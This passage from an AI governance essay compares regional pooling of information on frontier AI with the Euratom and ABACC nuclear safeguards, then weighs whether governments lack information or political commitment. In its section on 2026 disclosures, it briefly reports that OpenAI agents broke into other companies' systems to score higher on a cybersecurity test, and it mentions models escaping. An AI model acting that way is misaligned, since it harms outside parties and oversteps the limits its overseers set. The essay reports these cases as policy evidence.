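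Shared staff would be affordable. If ASEAN's 11 members equally split the $84 million a year that IFP recommends for CAISI, each would pay less than $8 million. Finding 184 people who can test frontier models would be harder, especially if members wanted to keep their best experts at home.

Bargaining power could produce the most information, but it is the hardest to pool. Suppose a developer would earn $5 million a year in each of ten countries, and answering a regulator's questions and hosting its testers would cost $20 million. No country could get answers alone, because the developer would rather leave. If all ten agreed on a single set of questions and tests, the developer would lose $50 million by refusing and would probably cooperate. But if six of them then let it sell without answering, the other four would be worth only $20 million, and the developer could leave them at no loss.

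### Euratom

Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, in 1957. Its treaty makes the European Commission responsible for safeguards, meaning checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from its declared use. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) explains how they work. The operator of each site describes the installation to the Commission and keeps records of the nuclear material it uses, produces and ships. The operator reports directly to the Commission and must also notify its own government, but the government has no right to intervene.

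The inspectors work for the Commission rather than for any member state. They can enter at any time and have access to all the places, data and people they need. The Commission must consult a state before an inspector's first assignment there, and the state can send officials with the inspector if they don't slow the inspection down. Operators usually know about a visit in advance, because material is hard to divert from many installations, such as power reactors. But 82 inspections in 2020 and 62 in 2021 were unannounced or at short notice.

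If anyone obstructs an inspection, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice to order the inspection, and the president must decide within three days. Penalties for operators range from a warning to the removal of their nuclear material. The bulletin lists eight cases, all between 1990 and 2006. Seven ended in a warning, and in the other the Commission placed a German company under administration.

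The Commission also sends reports on nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which runs safeguards worldwide, and inspectors from the two bodies sometimes visit sites together. Euratom's safeguards are older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. Euratom's members wanted to keep their own inspections, so they had the treaty worded to let states make a safeguards agreement as a group.

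The founders had a practical reason to accept all this, because the United States, the world's largest supplier of nuclear material in the 1950s, would export only material that stayed traceable and in civilian use. Safeguards were also meant to stop West Germany from building a bomb. Member states with nuclear weapons, today only France, can keep their military material out of the system, so joining did not require them to open their weapons programmes.

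### ABACC

Argentina and Brazil had no common institutions like these when they began inspecting each other. In 1991 they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, known as ABACC. Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues (2021), in *30 years of ABACC*, describe its procedure in detail:

1. Each operator describes its facility in a technical questionnaire and keeps accounts of its nuclear material. The national nuclear authorities stand between ABACC and the operators, whereas Euratom deals with operators directly.
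2. Before a visit, ABACC briefs the inspectors on the previous inventory, the changes since then and any unresolved discrepancies. It also gives them seals and measuring equipment.
3. Brazilians inspect Argentine sites and Argentines inspect Brazilian ones. They audit the accounts, count and weigh material, take samples, and check the seals and surveillance cameras.
4. The inspectors write a report with their own conclusions, and headquarters evaluates it. If a discrepancy remains unexplained, it goes to a commission with two members from each country. A country that has broken the agreement must then put things right.
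5. ABACC sends its inspection reports to the IAEA, which takes measurements of its own and reaches its own conclusion.

In *ABACC to the future*, Dunlap (2022) puts the system's budget at about $5 million a year, which the two countries share equally. In 2020 it carried out 114 inspections, taking 889 inspector-days. Costs stay low partly because the inspectors have ordinary jobs in their own country's nuclear industry and are not permanent staff. They therefore also know how nuclear plants work.

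Before 1991, neither Argentina nor Brazil had accepted internationally recognized checks on its nuclear programme, and each worried that the other might want a bomb, according to ABACC's *Nuclear Verification in Argentina and Brazil* (1997). Other countries worried about both. Inspections could reassure everyone, but the two governments took years to accept them. They signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, while both were military regimes, and grew closer after democracy returned to Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. From the mid-1980s, a technical group met every month, alternating between the countries, to design a common system of accounts.

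Dunlap interviewed two ABACC directors in 2014. They thought three conditions made the agency possible: compatible technical systems, political and military confidence between Argentina and Brazil, and willingness to accept strict inspection. One of them, Sonia Fernández Moreno, said trust had developed first among engineers and only later among politicians, and she doubted the model would take hold elsewhere. Her Brazilian colleague, Orpet Peixoto, thought parts of it could work even in the Middle East. So far her doubts look justified. ABACC still has only two members, while 114 countries belong to nuclear-weapon-free zones. The directors said many states find these zones much easier to join.

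### How far the nuclear comparison holds

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* gives a good reason for comparing AI chips with nuclear material. Many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A regional register of chips might therefore be easier to set up than Euratom's accounts were. Inspectors could count the chips in a building and check the total against the owner's declaration.

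Governments could not track AI models the way inspectors track uranium. If someone steals uranium, the inventory comes up short, but someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. Nuclear inspectors can also find traces of undeclared work. In 2020, ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine nuclear inspection agency, took 38 swipe samples to look for uranium particles. A training run leaves nothing comparable in the building, although the computers may keep logs that an inspector could examine.

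Location is a bigger problem, because Euratom and ABACC inspect sites inside their own territory and most frontier development happens elsewhere. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud facilities in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips used for AI. An African or Latin American inspectorate with all of Euratom's powers could visit every data centre in its region without finding a frontier training run.

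Southeast Asia is in a better position, since American companies install chips in countries such as Malaysia. If Malaysia alone required owners to report who was using their chips, a company could build its next data centre in a neighbouring country. A rule covering all of ASEAN would make this harder, though members would still not learn what the models could do.

The incentives also differ. In the 1950s the supplier wanted to know what its customers were doing, and it could refuse to sell them nuclear fuel. Chip exporters could make a similar demand today, but it would give Washington information about Southeast Asia rather than the reverse. Argentina and Brazil each opened their own nuclear sites in order to see the other's. A region without a frontier developer could not offer that kind of exchange, but it could offer a developer customers, or test results in languages the developer knows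 little about.

Crossed inspection is probably the part of ABACC that would transfer best. Neighbouring countries could use government staff to check each other's data centre registers or repeat each other's model tests. This would show them whether they could trust each other's figures, though it would reveal little about frontier AI. A regional AI body would also have no equivalent of the IAEA to report to.

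### Regional initiatives on AI

In February 2024 ASEAN released a guide to AI governance and ethics, which was later expanded to cover generative AI. VOV World, a Vietnamese broadcaster, describes it as practical guidance for organizations that design, develop or deploy AI for commercial purposes, with recommendations for governments. The guide sets out principles but is not a means of collecting information on AI development.

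Member governments could use ASEAN's planned AI safety network, ASEAN AI SAFE, to exchange test results. According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, the network will share knowledge, coordinate research and support the development of safeguards, but it will be voluntary and non-binding. Developers and member governments will therefore have no duty to give it any information.

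The network has also been slow to start. In August 2025, ASEAN's secretary-general hoped it would be formally established by early 2026 (Kao, *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit*, 2025). The region's leaders adopted a declaration that October, and by January 2026 their digital ministers had endorsed it and chosen Kuala Lumpur for the secretariat (The Star, *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*, 2026). But in July, the secretary-general was still promising formal establishment "within this year" (ASEAN, *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance*, 2026).

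The African Union endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. It encourages member states to develop skills, data, computing capacity and national rules. These could eventually help African governments test models, but the strategy does not collect information from developers.

Latin American governments adopted a declaration on AI ethics in Santiago in 2023 and a regional roadmap in Montevideo in 2024. Both set out principles and plans for cooperation. The UN's regional economic commission and Chile's national AI centre also produce an index that compares countries' infrastructure, skills and policies. The index contains data on how ready Latin America is to use and develop AI, but very little on what frontier developers are doing.

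### The international measurement network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science comes closest to pooling information about frontier models. It began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and later changed its name to reflect a focus on how to test models. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists its ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only member from Africa, Singapore is the only one from ASEAN, and there are none from Latin America.

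The network's members have run three joint testing exercises, the latest on AI agents. The exercises produce some information about capabilities, but they are mainly meant to improve the tests. The United States, which has the most frontier developers, is not on the published lists of participants for the language and agent exercises. The network has no power to demand access to a model, and there is no public sign that it collects reports on training runs or unreleased systems.

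In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on good practice. The guidance covers how to choose tests, how to bring out a model's full ability, and which settings and logs to record so that others can compare the results. Pooling depends on this guidance. If Kenya gave a model one attempt per question and Singapore gave it ten, their scores would be of little use for comparing how well the model handles Swahili and Malay.

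Members have also published advice on narrower questions. Canada's institute recommends publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding details that could help an attacker or end up in a model's training data. France's institute recommends that evaluators with few resources first ask what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. A small government could follow this advice without joining the network.

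### An agreement to prevent superintelligence

Some proposals would form coalitions of countries based on shared interests rather than geography. MIRI, a US research institute that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The coalition would limit the scale of AI training, track chips, restrict dangerous research and verify that members complied.

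A related proposal would let middle powers start without either superpower. It would take effect once the signatories had at least 20% of both the world's GDP and its population, a threshold the European Union and India could roughly meet together. Members would accept monitoring of the kind MIRI describes. They would also restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with non-members, and impose penalties that grew heavier, up to complete economic isolation, as a country's AI research became more dangerous. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence.

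Coalition members could inspect each other's data centres, but they would have no inspectors in the United States and China, where the projects they fear are. They could see large data centres there by satellite, but not the research or capabilities that are supposed to trigger the penalties. If the coalition acted on the wrong evidence, an embargo would do its members a lot of economic damage, and using force could start a war.

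MIRI argues that an agreement can work without worldwide membership if the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing, because members could then detect and deter AI development elsewhere. This is plausible if the coalition includes the United States. Without the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could still restrict memory chips and essential chipmaking machines and materials, but they would not control the largest cloud companies and could do little about chips that American and Chinese developers already had.

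### Seeing the frontier by building there

Abecassis and colleagues propose that middle powers, which they call bridge powers, develop frontier models together. The main aim is to avoid dependence on American or Chinese AI, but the partnership would also give its members insight that no reporting duty provides, because their own staff would see how training went, which abilities appeared unexpectedly and which safeguards failed. Members still couldn't see inside OpenAI's unreleased models, but they would have a much better idea of what to ask about them.

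Members would pool computing capacity, researchers and data. Abecassis and colleagues point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They project that the largest training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computing cluster it needs will cost over $20 billion. They think no middle power could sustain these costs alone, but a group could.

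Their timetable already looks optimistic. It assumed that Europe would have five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the Commission only opened the tender in July 2026, with up to €10 billion of public money for up to seven sites. Five American companies were expecting to spend over $700 billion that year, much of it on AI. With 100,000 H100s, a partnership could train a model the size of Grok 4 in about five months, so it might reach the 2025 frontier some years late. Its staff would learn a lot from this, but less about the newest dangers.

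In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht advises these countries against trying to close the gap in energy, computing capacity and talent, which he thinks is too large. He suggests they instead become indispensable in something AI needs, such as chip-making equipment, industrial data or robotics, and trade it for access to advanced models. They could also trade it for information. The Netherlands, for example, could ask for early test results in return for cooperation on chip-making machines. Most of Africa and Latin America has less to trade, though some countries there have minerals or cheap energy.

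A government that helped build a frontier model would also acquire a developer's interests. It might be less willing to disclose an embarrassing incident or delay a release it had spent billions on. The partnership would need evaluators who did not report to the people building the model.

### Regional or global

Chatham House suggests that a few Nordic or Gulf states could coordinate more easily than a bloc as large and diverse as the European Union. It thinks sharing works best when the members face a common threat, trust each other and can enforce discipline. Argentina and Brazil largely fit this description, but the 11 members of ASEAN, which range from Singapore to Myanmar, fit it much less well.

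Regions that already have courts have another advantage. Euratom can get a binding order from the EU's court in three days. The IAEA has no court for disputes over its safeguards agreements, and nobody has used the arbitration panels those agreements provide for. ASEAN has no equivalent of the EU's court. The East African Community and the Andean Community do have courts, so they may be better places to start than the African Union or Latin America as a whole.

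Separate regional systems would duplicate some work. A developer with limited patience for foreign regulators might answer only the European Union. ABACC and the IAEA had a similar problem because they inspect the same sites. They agreed on about 40 sets of common procedures for sharing equipment, but each still draws its own conclusions. Regional AI bodies could likewise use one questionnaire and one set of tests, and the measurement network's guidance would be a reasonable basis for both.

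Stopping developers from withholding their products is harder. Leicht warns that in a country without a strong sector that uses AI, the cost of complying with local rules may make a full range of services unprofitable to offer. People in the region might then use the products anyway. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Gomes argues that restricting access without providing an alternative pushes people towards services that are harder to audit, so a region that threatened a ban to gain visibility could end up with less visibility than before.

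Finally, a region may need the US government to tolerate its plans. When the US government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026, no regional agreement could have kept them connected. Brookings also describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI. The draft said that signing Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, was incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent. Its likely target was a new Chinese-led AI organization, but the wording could also cover a joint frontier project among middle powers. It is much less likely to cover an exchange of test results and incident reports, which would take no business from American companies.

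## The argument that political commitment is what is missing

A region could pool every test result and incident report its members have and still do nothing with them. Some critics think governments are already in roughly this position. Their argument has three premises:

1. Governments know enough about AI to justify some action.
2. They have not taken it.
3. The reasons they give are competition, economic growth and pressure from industry, not ignorance.

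If all three are true, more information would change little. The argument requires only that officials know enough to justify a modest rule, such as a duty to keep AI agents from escaping their test environments. Governments probably know that much, even if they don't know which model could help someone make a weapon. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, cites the Bletchley Declaration, which countries signed at a 2023 summit, as a sign that governments increasingly recognize the danger of large-scale accidents and misuse.

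### What happens after detection

The argument is older than frontier AI. Around 1960, when American officials were discussing a nuclear test ban, much of the debate was about how to detect violations. Fred Iklé, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, thought the consequences of detection mattered just as much. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960), he argued that the risk of detection would not deter a country unless it expected the consequences to outweigh what it gained by cheating. He developed the idea in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", which *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) discusses in detail.

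Iklé considered several responses to a violation:

- World opinion might turn against the violator, but people forget quickly.
- The injured country could impose sanctions, though it might have other long-term policies that it did not want to put at risk.
- It could restore the military situation that would have existed without the agreement. The violator then has little to lose, because it gains if nobody notices and ends up where it started if somebody does.
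- It could go further and punish the violator with a larger military build-up. This deters better, but the punishing country has to pay for the build-up and accept the danger of an arms race.

An AI regulator faces a similar choice. Suppose it finds out that a developer skipped a required safety test. If it only orders the developer to run the test, the developer has lost nothing and may have released its model months early. A fine or a temporary ban on sales would cost the developer money, but the government would have to accept a legal fight and perhaps slower progress at a leading company. The company can try to make these consequences look worse, for example by warning that a penalty would help Chinese competitors.

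Iklé still saw a role for detection. He thought evidence of a violation had to strike the public as authoritative and impartial, because public opinion would have to support the penalties. Better evidence can therefore make a government more willing to act. But Roberts points out that governments may also find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to act on it, so an official who asks for more information may already have enough.

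### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House makes a similar argument about international AI governance, blaming its problems on incentives rather than a lack of foresight. The United States has no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and currently prefers to shield them. China cannot accept rules that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. In Europe, Chatham House blames industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and worries about growth. France and Germany, for example, successfully lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products.

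The digital industry reportedly spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, over 50% more than four years earlier. Chatham House also compares the €1 billion that the EU allocated for enforcing and implementing the AI Act with the $527 billion that the largest cloud companies were expected to invest in 2026. This comparison is weaker evidence of a lack of commitment than the lobbying figures, since supervising a data centre costs far less than building one.

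Chatham House expects that rapid progress may become possible only when the harm from inaction becomes too great, as happened after the Chernobyl disaster and the 2008 financial crisis. It warns that rules written in a crisis are often bad, and that their quality depends on the institutions and technical tools that already exist. So even if political commitment is what is missing, governments still have a reason to set up testing agencies and incident reporting now, because politicians would then have a better idea of what to do when an emergency made them willing to act.

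Some of Chatham House's evidence also counts against the claim that ignorance is not the problem. Chatham House says that people still don't understand the consequences of failing to govern AI well, that AI is a peripheral concern for decision-makers, and that regulators lack the expertise and legal authority to evaluate models or compel disclosure. It also says that support for intervention disappears when people cannot agree on what AI can do. These are largely problems of knowledge. Experts may have plenty of foresight while the ministers who would have to act have very little. A government could then lack commitment partly because of what its leaders don't know, and more reports to a technical agency would help only if someone explained them to those leaders.

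### The delay of Europe's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act sets separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control a safety function in a machine. The rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

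*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the official reasons for the delay. Technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both late, which made compliance more expensive than legislators had expected. Nobody cited a lack of information about what the AI systems might do. This supports the view that ignorance did not cause the delay, but the official reasons are about preparation more than competition. Chatham House's explanation and the official one could both be right, because a government worried about growth may not hurry to set up an enforcement authority.

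The same regulation also made parts of the Act stricter by banning AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse, including systems whose makers fail to take adequate precautions against such use. Legislators wrote that the spread of "nudification" apps had created an urgent need for a ban. So harm that everyone could see did quickly lead to new rules. However, this ban was unusually easy to support because no large European industry depends on such apps, whereas the high-risk rules would have cost thousands of ordinary companies money.

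### The record in Washington

In 2025 the US Senate considered barring states from regulating AI for ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that the ban would prevent state legislators from acting and offer no national strategy, according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the provision, but Congress did not then pass a national law.

The best evidence that competition holds the government back comes from President Trump. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) reports that the June 2026 order on voluntary testing was a scaled-back version of a more ambitious draft. Trump withdrew that draft, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. In November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns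 against robust regulations* (2026). Since he already acknowledges that AI has bad elements, a lack of information does not explain his opposition.

It is harder to tell whether Congress lacks commitment. On July 23, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors from both parties. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), by an advocate of such laws, describes it as a federal framework for transparency in model development, oversight and incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill came seven weeks after a 269-page discussion draft, which is fast for Congress. But Congress had not passed it by early December. One of the main disputes was whether federal law should override state AI laws. Legislators who disagree about this may all want to regulate AI, so a stalled bill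 doesn't prove that they lack commitment.

Pressure from industry has also become more mixed. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's June proposal for mandatory testing would cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending. By November, Amodei had gone further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing to let the government block risky training, place evaluators inside AI companies, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping regulation for its own benefit. That is possible, but the June proposal would have exempted smaller competitors, which makes it less likely to shut them out of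 the market.

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for a slowdown now, so the statement shows concern more than agreement on any particular rule.

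In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. If such a law passes, the election will have increased political commitment without giving officials any new information about AI models.

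However, the new commitment might not extend to frontier development. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Koonin had observed in June that public resistance in the US was overwhelmingly about how people use AI, not about whether the country should develop the most advanced systems. Voters could therefore get strict rules on chatbots for children while developers kept training frontier models much as before.

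The record broadly supports the premise that competition and growth hold governments back, at least for the Trump administration. The premise that governments have not acted needs more qualification, because California, New York and Europe have laws on AI. Chatham House observes, more accurately, that most existing efforts go no further than transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint.

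### From Mythos to the June order

Information may still have changed what politicians were willing to do. The most promising example is the eight weeks after Anthropic brought its Mythos model to the Trump administration's attention on April 7, 2026 (Steidler, *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal*). Until then the administration had mostly worked against new rules, revoking Biden's reporting requirement, trying to override state laws, and in March asking Congress for a single national standard. On June 2 Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit advanced models for testing, and within days Obernolte and Trahan released their discussion draft.

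Two details suggest that Mythos made a difference. The June order used hacking ability, which Mythos was known for, to decide which models it covered. An administration responding to a more general worry about AI would probably have included biological weapons. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan also wrote that the announcement of Mythos had motivated her to support the bill.

Other explanations are possible. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that overrode state AI laws, and he would probably have kept looking without Mythos. Trahan may have had several reasons for agreeing and mentioned the one that was easiest to defend. California's law had taken effect in January, which gave companies a stronger reason to want a single federal rule. Developers had let the government test their models since 2024, so the order partly formalized what they were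 already doing. Koonin mentions that senior economic advisers had argued for releasing frontier models only after someone had shown they were safe, but it is unclear whether Mythos led them to that view.

Mythos probably affected the timing and subject of the order more than its strength. Trump had the same information when he withdrew the stronger draft as when he signed the weaker one. So the news about Mythos seems to have put the issue on his agenda, while his concern about American leadership limited what he did about it.

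The case also offers only partial support for compulsory monitoring, because Anthropic volunteered the information. A more secretive company might have kept quiet, and the government could have learned about the model much later. That is a good argument for a reporting duty, but the episode does not show how officials would have reacted to a routine report, which is easier to ignore than a company's warning that its own product is too dangerous to release.

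A second disclosure came in July, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, and that the incident led OpenAI to pause its training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading supporter of fast AI development, said afterwards that the industry might have to pace itself to give society time to adapt. In August, the congressman Josh Gottheimer cited the escapes of OpenAI and Anthropic models as evidence that mandatory rules were needed (*Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition*, 2026).

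Altman's change of position is the stronger evidence of the two because it went against his earlier views, whereas Gottheimer may have favoured regulation anyway. The FRONTIER Act came two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but it can't have been a response, because its sponsors had been working on it for months. The administration responded to the incidents with the voluntary White House Accord. The July information changed what some influential people said, but by December it had not led to a binding federal rule.

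### Restraint that depends on seeing rivals

The strongest objection to the commitment argument is that governments may refuse to act because they can't see what their rivals are doing. If so, a leader who blames inaction on competition with China lacks visibility as well as commitment. Harack and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both be better off cooperating, but each does better by cheating if it can get away with it. They argue that verification can allow governments to accept agreements they would otherwise have to reject. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, took decades because countries would not agree to it until they had worked out how to verify compliance.

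A simple calculation shows how this could work for AI. Suppose a government is considering an agreement with one rival to slow development. Slowing down costs the country 10. If the rival also slows down, the country avoids an expected harm of H. If the rival secretly continues, the harm is not averted and the country loses another 25 by falling behind. If the government thinks the rival will comply with probability c, its expected gain from signing is

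c × H − 10 − (1 − c) × 25

| Harm averted if both comply (H) | Chance that the rival complies (c) | Expected gain from signing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5 | −7.5 |
| 30 | 0.8 | 9 |
| 8 | 0.8 | −8.6 |
| 8 | 1 | −2 |

A government that puts the harm at 30 will refuse if it thinks the rival is as likely to cheat as to comply. It will sign if verification raises the chance of compliance above about 0.64, even though its priorities have not changed. To outsiders, its earlier refusal would have looked like a lack of commitment. But a government that puts the harm at 8 will refuse even if it is certain that the rival will comply, because it would lose more by slowing down than it expects to gain.

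The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" seem to have the first kind of government in mind. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they wrote that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to coordinate do not yet exist. They wanted the government to help build those tools before anyone had to use them.

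Harack and colleagues think governments could verify detailed rules about what happens inside data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, though they cannot do so yet. One scheme would install special-purpose hardware in data centres to record evidence of what the chips were doing. The parties would then analyse the evidence in a separate data centre that they had all inspected, using methods that kept its contents private. Governments would need some commitment to begin with, because somebody would have to pay for years of research and construction before there was any agreement to verify. Harack and colleagues also accept that verification is not enough without enforcement, as Iklé argued.

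### Inspections that reveal too much

Two governments that wanted an agreement might still be unable to accept the inspections it would require. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a bargain between a country that might build new weapons and a rival that wants to monitor it. Monitoring must be open enough that the rival would probably detect cheating, but not so open that the rival learns how to win a war or an arms race. Suppose the rival needs at least a 60% chance of detecting a violation each month, but any inspection that gave it more than a 40% chance would expose too many other secrets. No level of openness would meet both requirements.

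The minimum level of openness rises if the monitored country could develop the weapon quickly or if the weapon would greatly shift the balance of power. The maximum falls if the country keeps other secrets in the same places. If inspections revealed only whether the country was complying, the two sides could always reach an agreement, no matter how tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a violation would leave the rival no worse off than without an agreement, and both sides would save the cost of competing until the violation.

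Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, because checking those limits would have required inspectors. In the 1980s the US designed a sensor to check missiles leaving a Soviet factory. It could detect a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones, which helped make a treaty possible.

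If their theory is right, much of what looks like weak political commitment results from this trade-off. They argue that hawks oppose arms control because no country will accept inspections open enough to reassure them. In a later book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty created by leadership changes or social unrest can enable agreements. The two views are compatible, since a new leader might decide that an old secret is no longer worth protecting.

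The trade-off looks severe for frontier AI. A data centre may serve an army, a bank and a chatbot company at once, so an inspector checking for a banned training run could learn a good deal about all three. An inspector who copied a model's weights would also have the model itself, whereas one who learned how a missile worked would still have to build it. The theory would predict China's refusal to open its weights and training to outsiders, but a government that did not want limits would refuse too.

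Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that could ease the problem: a trusted third party that reports only whether a country is complying, better remote sensing, and more open societies. The hardware Harack and colleagues propose would work somewhat like the missile sensor.

### Verification and self-interest together

Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, doubts that solving verification would be enough. He argues that countries keep agreements only when doing so requires little sacrifice, and that AI matters too much to military and economic power for restraint to meet that condition. Limits on AI development could also disappoint doctors, farmers, teachers and software companies, whereas few people outside the defence industry lose money when a government gives up a weapon. Koonin therefore thinks no administration could maintain such limits indefinitely.

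On this account, poor visibility and weak commitment are both obstacles, so improving only one would not be enough. But Koonin exaggerates how hard AI is to see. He writes that a national AI programme has no unique observable footprint and that a bedroom could serve as a laboratory. This is true of small models and much algorithmic research, but nobody can train a frontier model in a bedroom, and the data centres needed are among the easiest buildings to find. He is more convincing when he says that outsiders can't easily distinguish AI training from other uses of a data centre.

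Koonin also treats self-interest as independent of verification. But how much a country loses by restraining itself depends largely on whether its rivals do the same, so better verification could make an agreement easier to keep. Verification would not make up for the lost medical and economic benefits, which is why his third constraint may be the most lasting. The size of those losses depends on the rule, though. Doctors and farmers would lose very little from a ban on using AI to design biological weapons, and Koonin supports agreements on narrow dangers of this kind.

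### Commitment before visibility

Governments need some political commitment before they can see much of AI development, because they have to adopt a reporting duty and enforce it. Chatham House lists transparency requirements among the rules that companies have commercial reasons to resist. A government that could not overcome this resistance would learn only what developers chose to share.

This fact partly supports the commitment argument, because it means visibility cannot be a purely technical first step. But passing a reporting duty takes much less commitment than halting a model's release. A government that could not halt a release might still pass a reporting duty, and what it learned might then make it more willing to act.

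Political commitment also changes, and a law can preserve some of it. European legislators gave the Commission its power to question AI developers in 2024, before the political mood turned towards competitiveness. In August 2026 the Commission could use that power without asking them again. The reporting duty that Biden imposed on developers lasted less than 15 months because it rested on an executive order, which the next president could revoke alone. Supporters of visibility therefore have a good reason to prefer legislation, and to seek it when public attention is high.

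### Disclosure in place of stronger rules

A reporting duty could also make stronger rules less likely. Politicians who have passed a disclosure law can tell voters that they have dealt with AI, and companies can argue for waiting to see how the law works before adding another. Chatham House worries that recent efforts may document the industry's behaviour without changing it.

California offers some support for this worry. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. The governor vetoed it, and its author, Senator Scott Wiener, then wrote SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. But the veto came first, so SB 53 did not displace the stronger bill. Without SB 53, California might have had no frontier AI law.

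Its sponsors' later actions also count against the worry. In September 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on developers to negotiate a framework for pacing AI development that third parties could verify. The signatories, who included Wiener, had sponsored the laws in California, New York and Illinois. They wrote that the framework should not replace state, federal or international action. Passing disclosure laws had evidently not satisfied them, but they had wanted strong rules from the start, so their less interested colleagues would be a better test.

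Bores and colleagues turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Being too slow is a separate problem from lacking visibility or commitment, since even a well-informed and determined legislature may need a year to pass a law.

A disclosure law is most likely to substitute for stronger rules when it forbids them. OpenAI's blueprint, for example, would override state laws on the same risks. If Congress adopted such a plan, a disclosure rule would replace stronger state rules, however committed the states were. A disclosure law that let states go further would be much less likely to have this effect.

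Koonin proposes record-keeping as a substitute for approval before release. American developers would have to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body to examine. He thinks approval implies a power to stop AI development that no single country has. He also warns that documentation rules can turn into "compliance theater", in which companies produce paperwork that makes nobody safer. A legislature could reduce that risk by stating in advance what a bad report would trigger, such as an independent test or a delay.

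### Rival states and a state's own companies

Many of these arguments are about countries that cannot give each other orders, but a government has authority over the companies on its own territory and can inspect them without their agreement.

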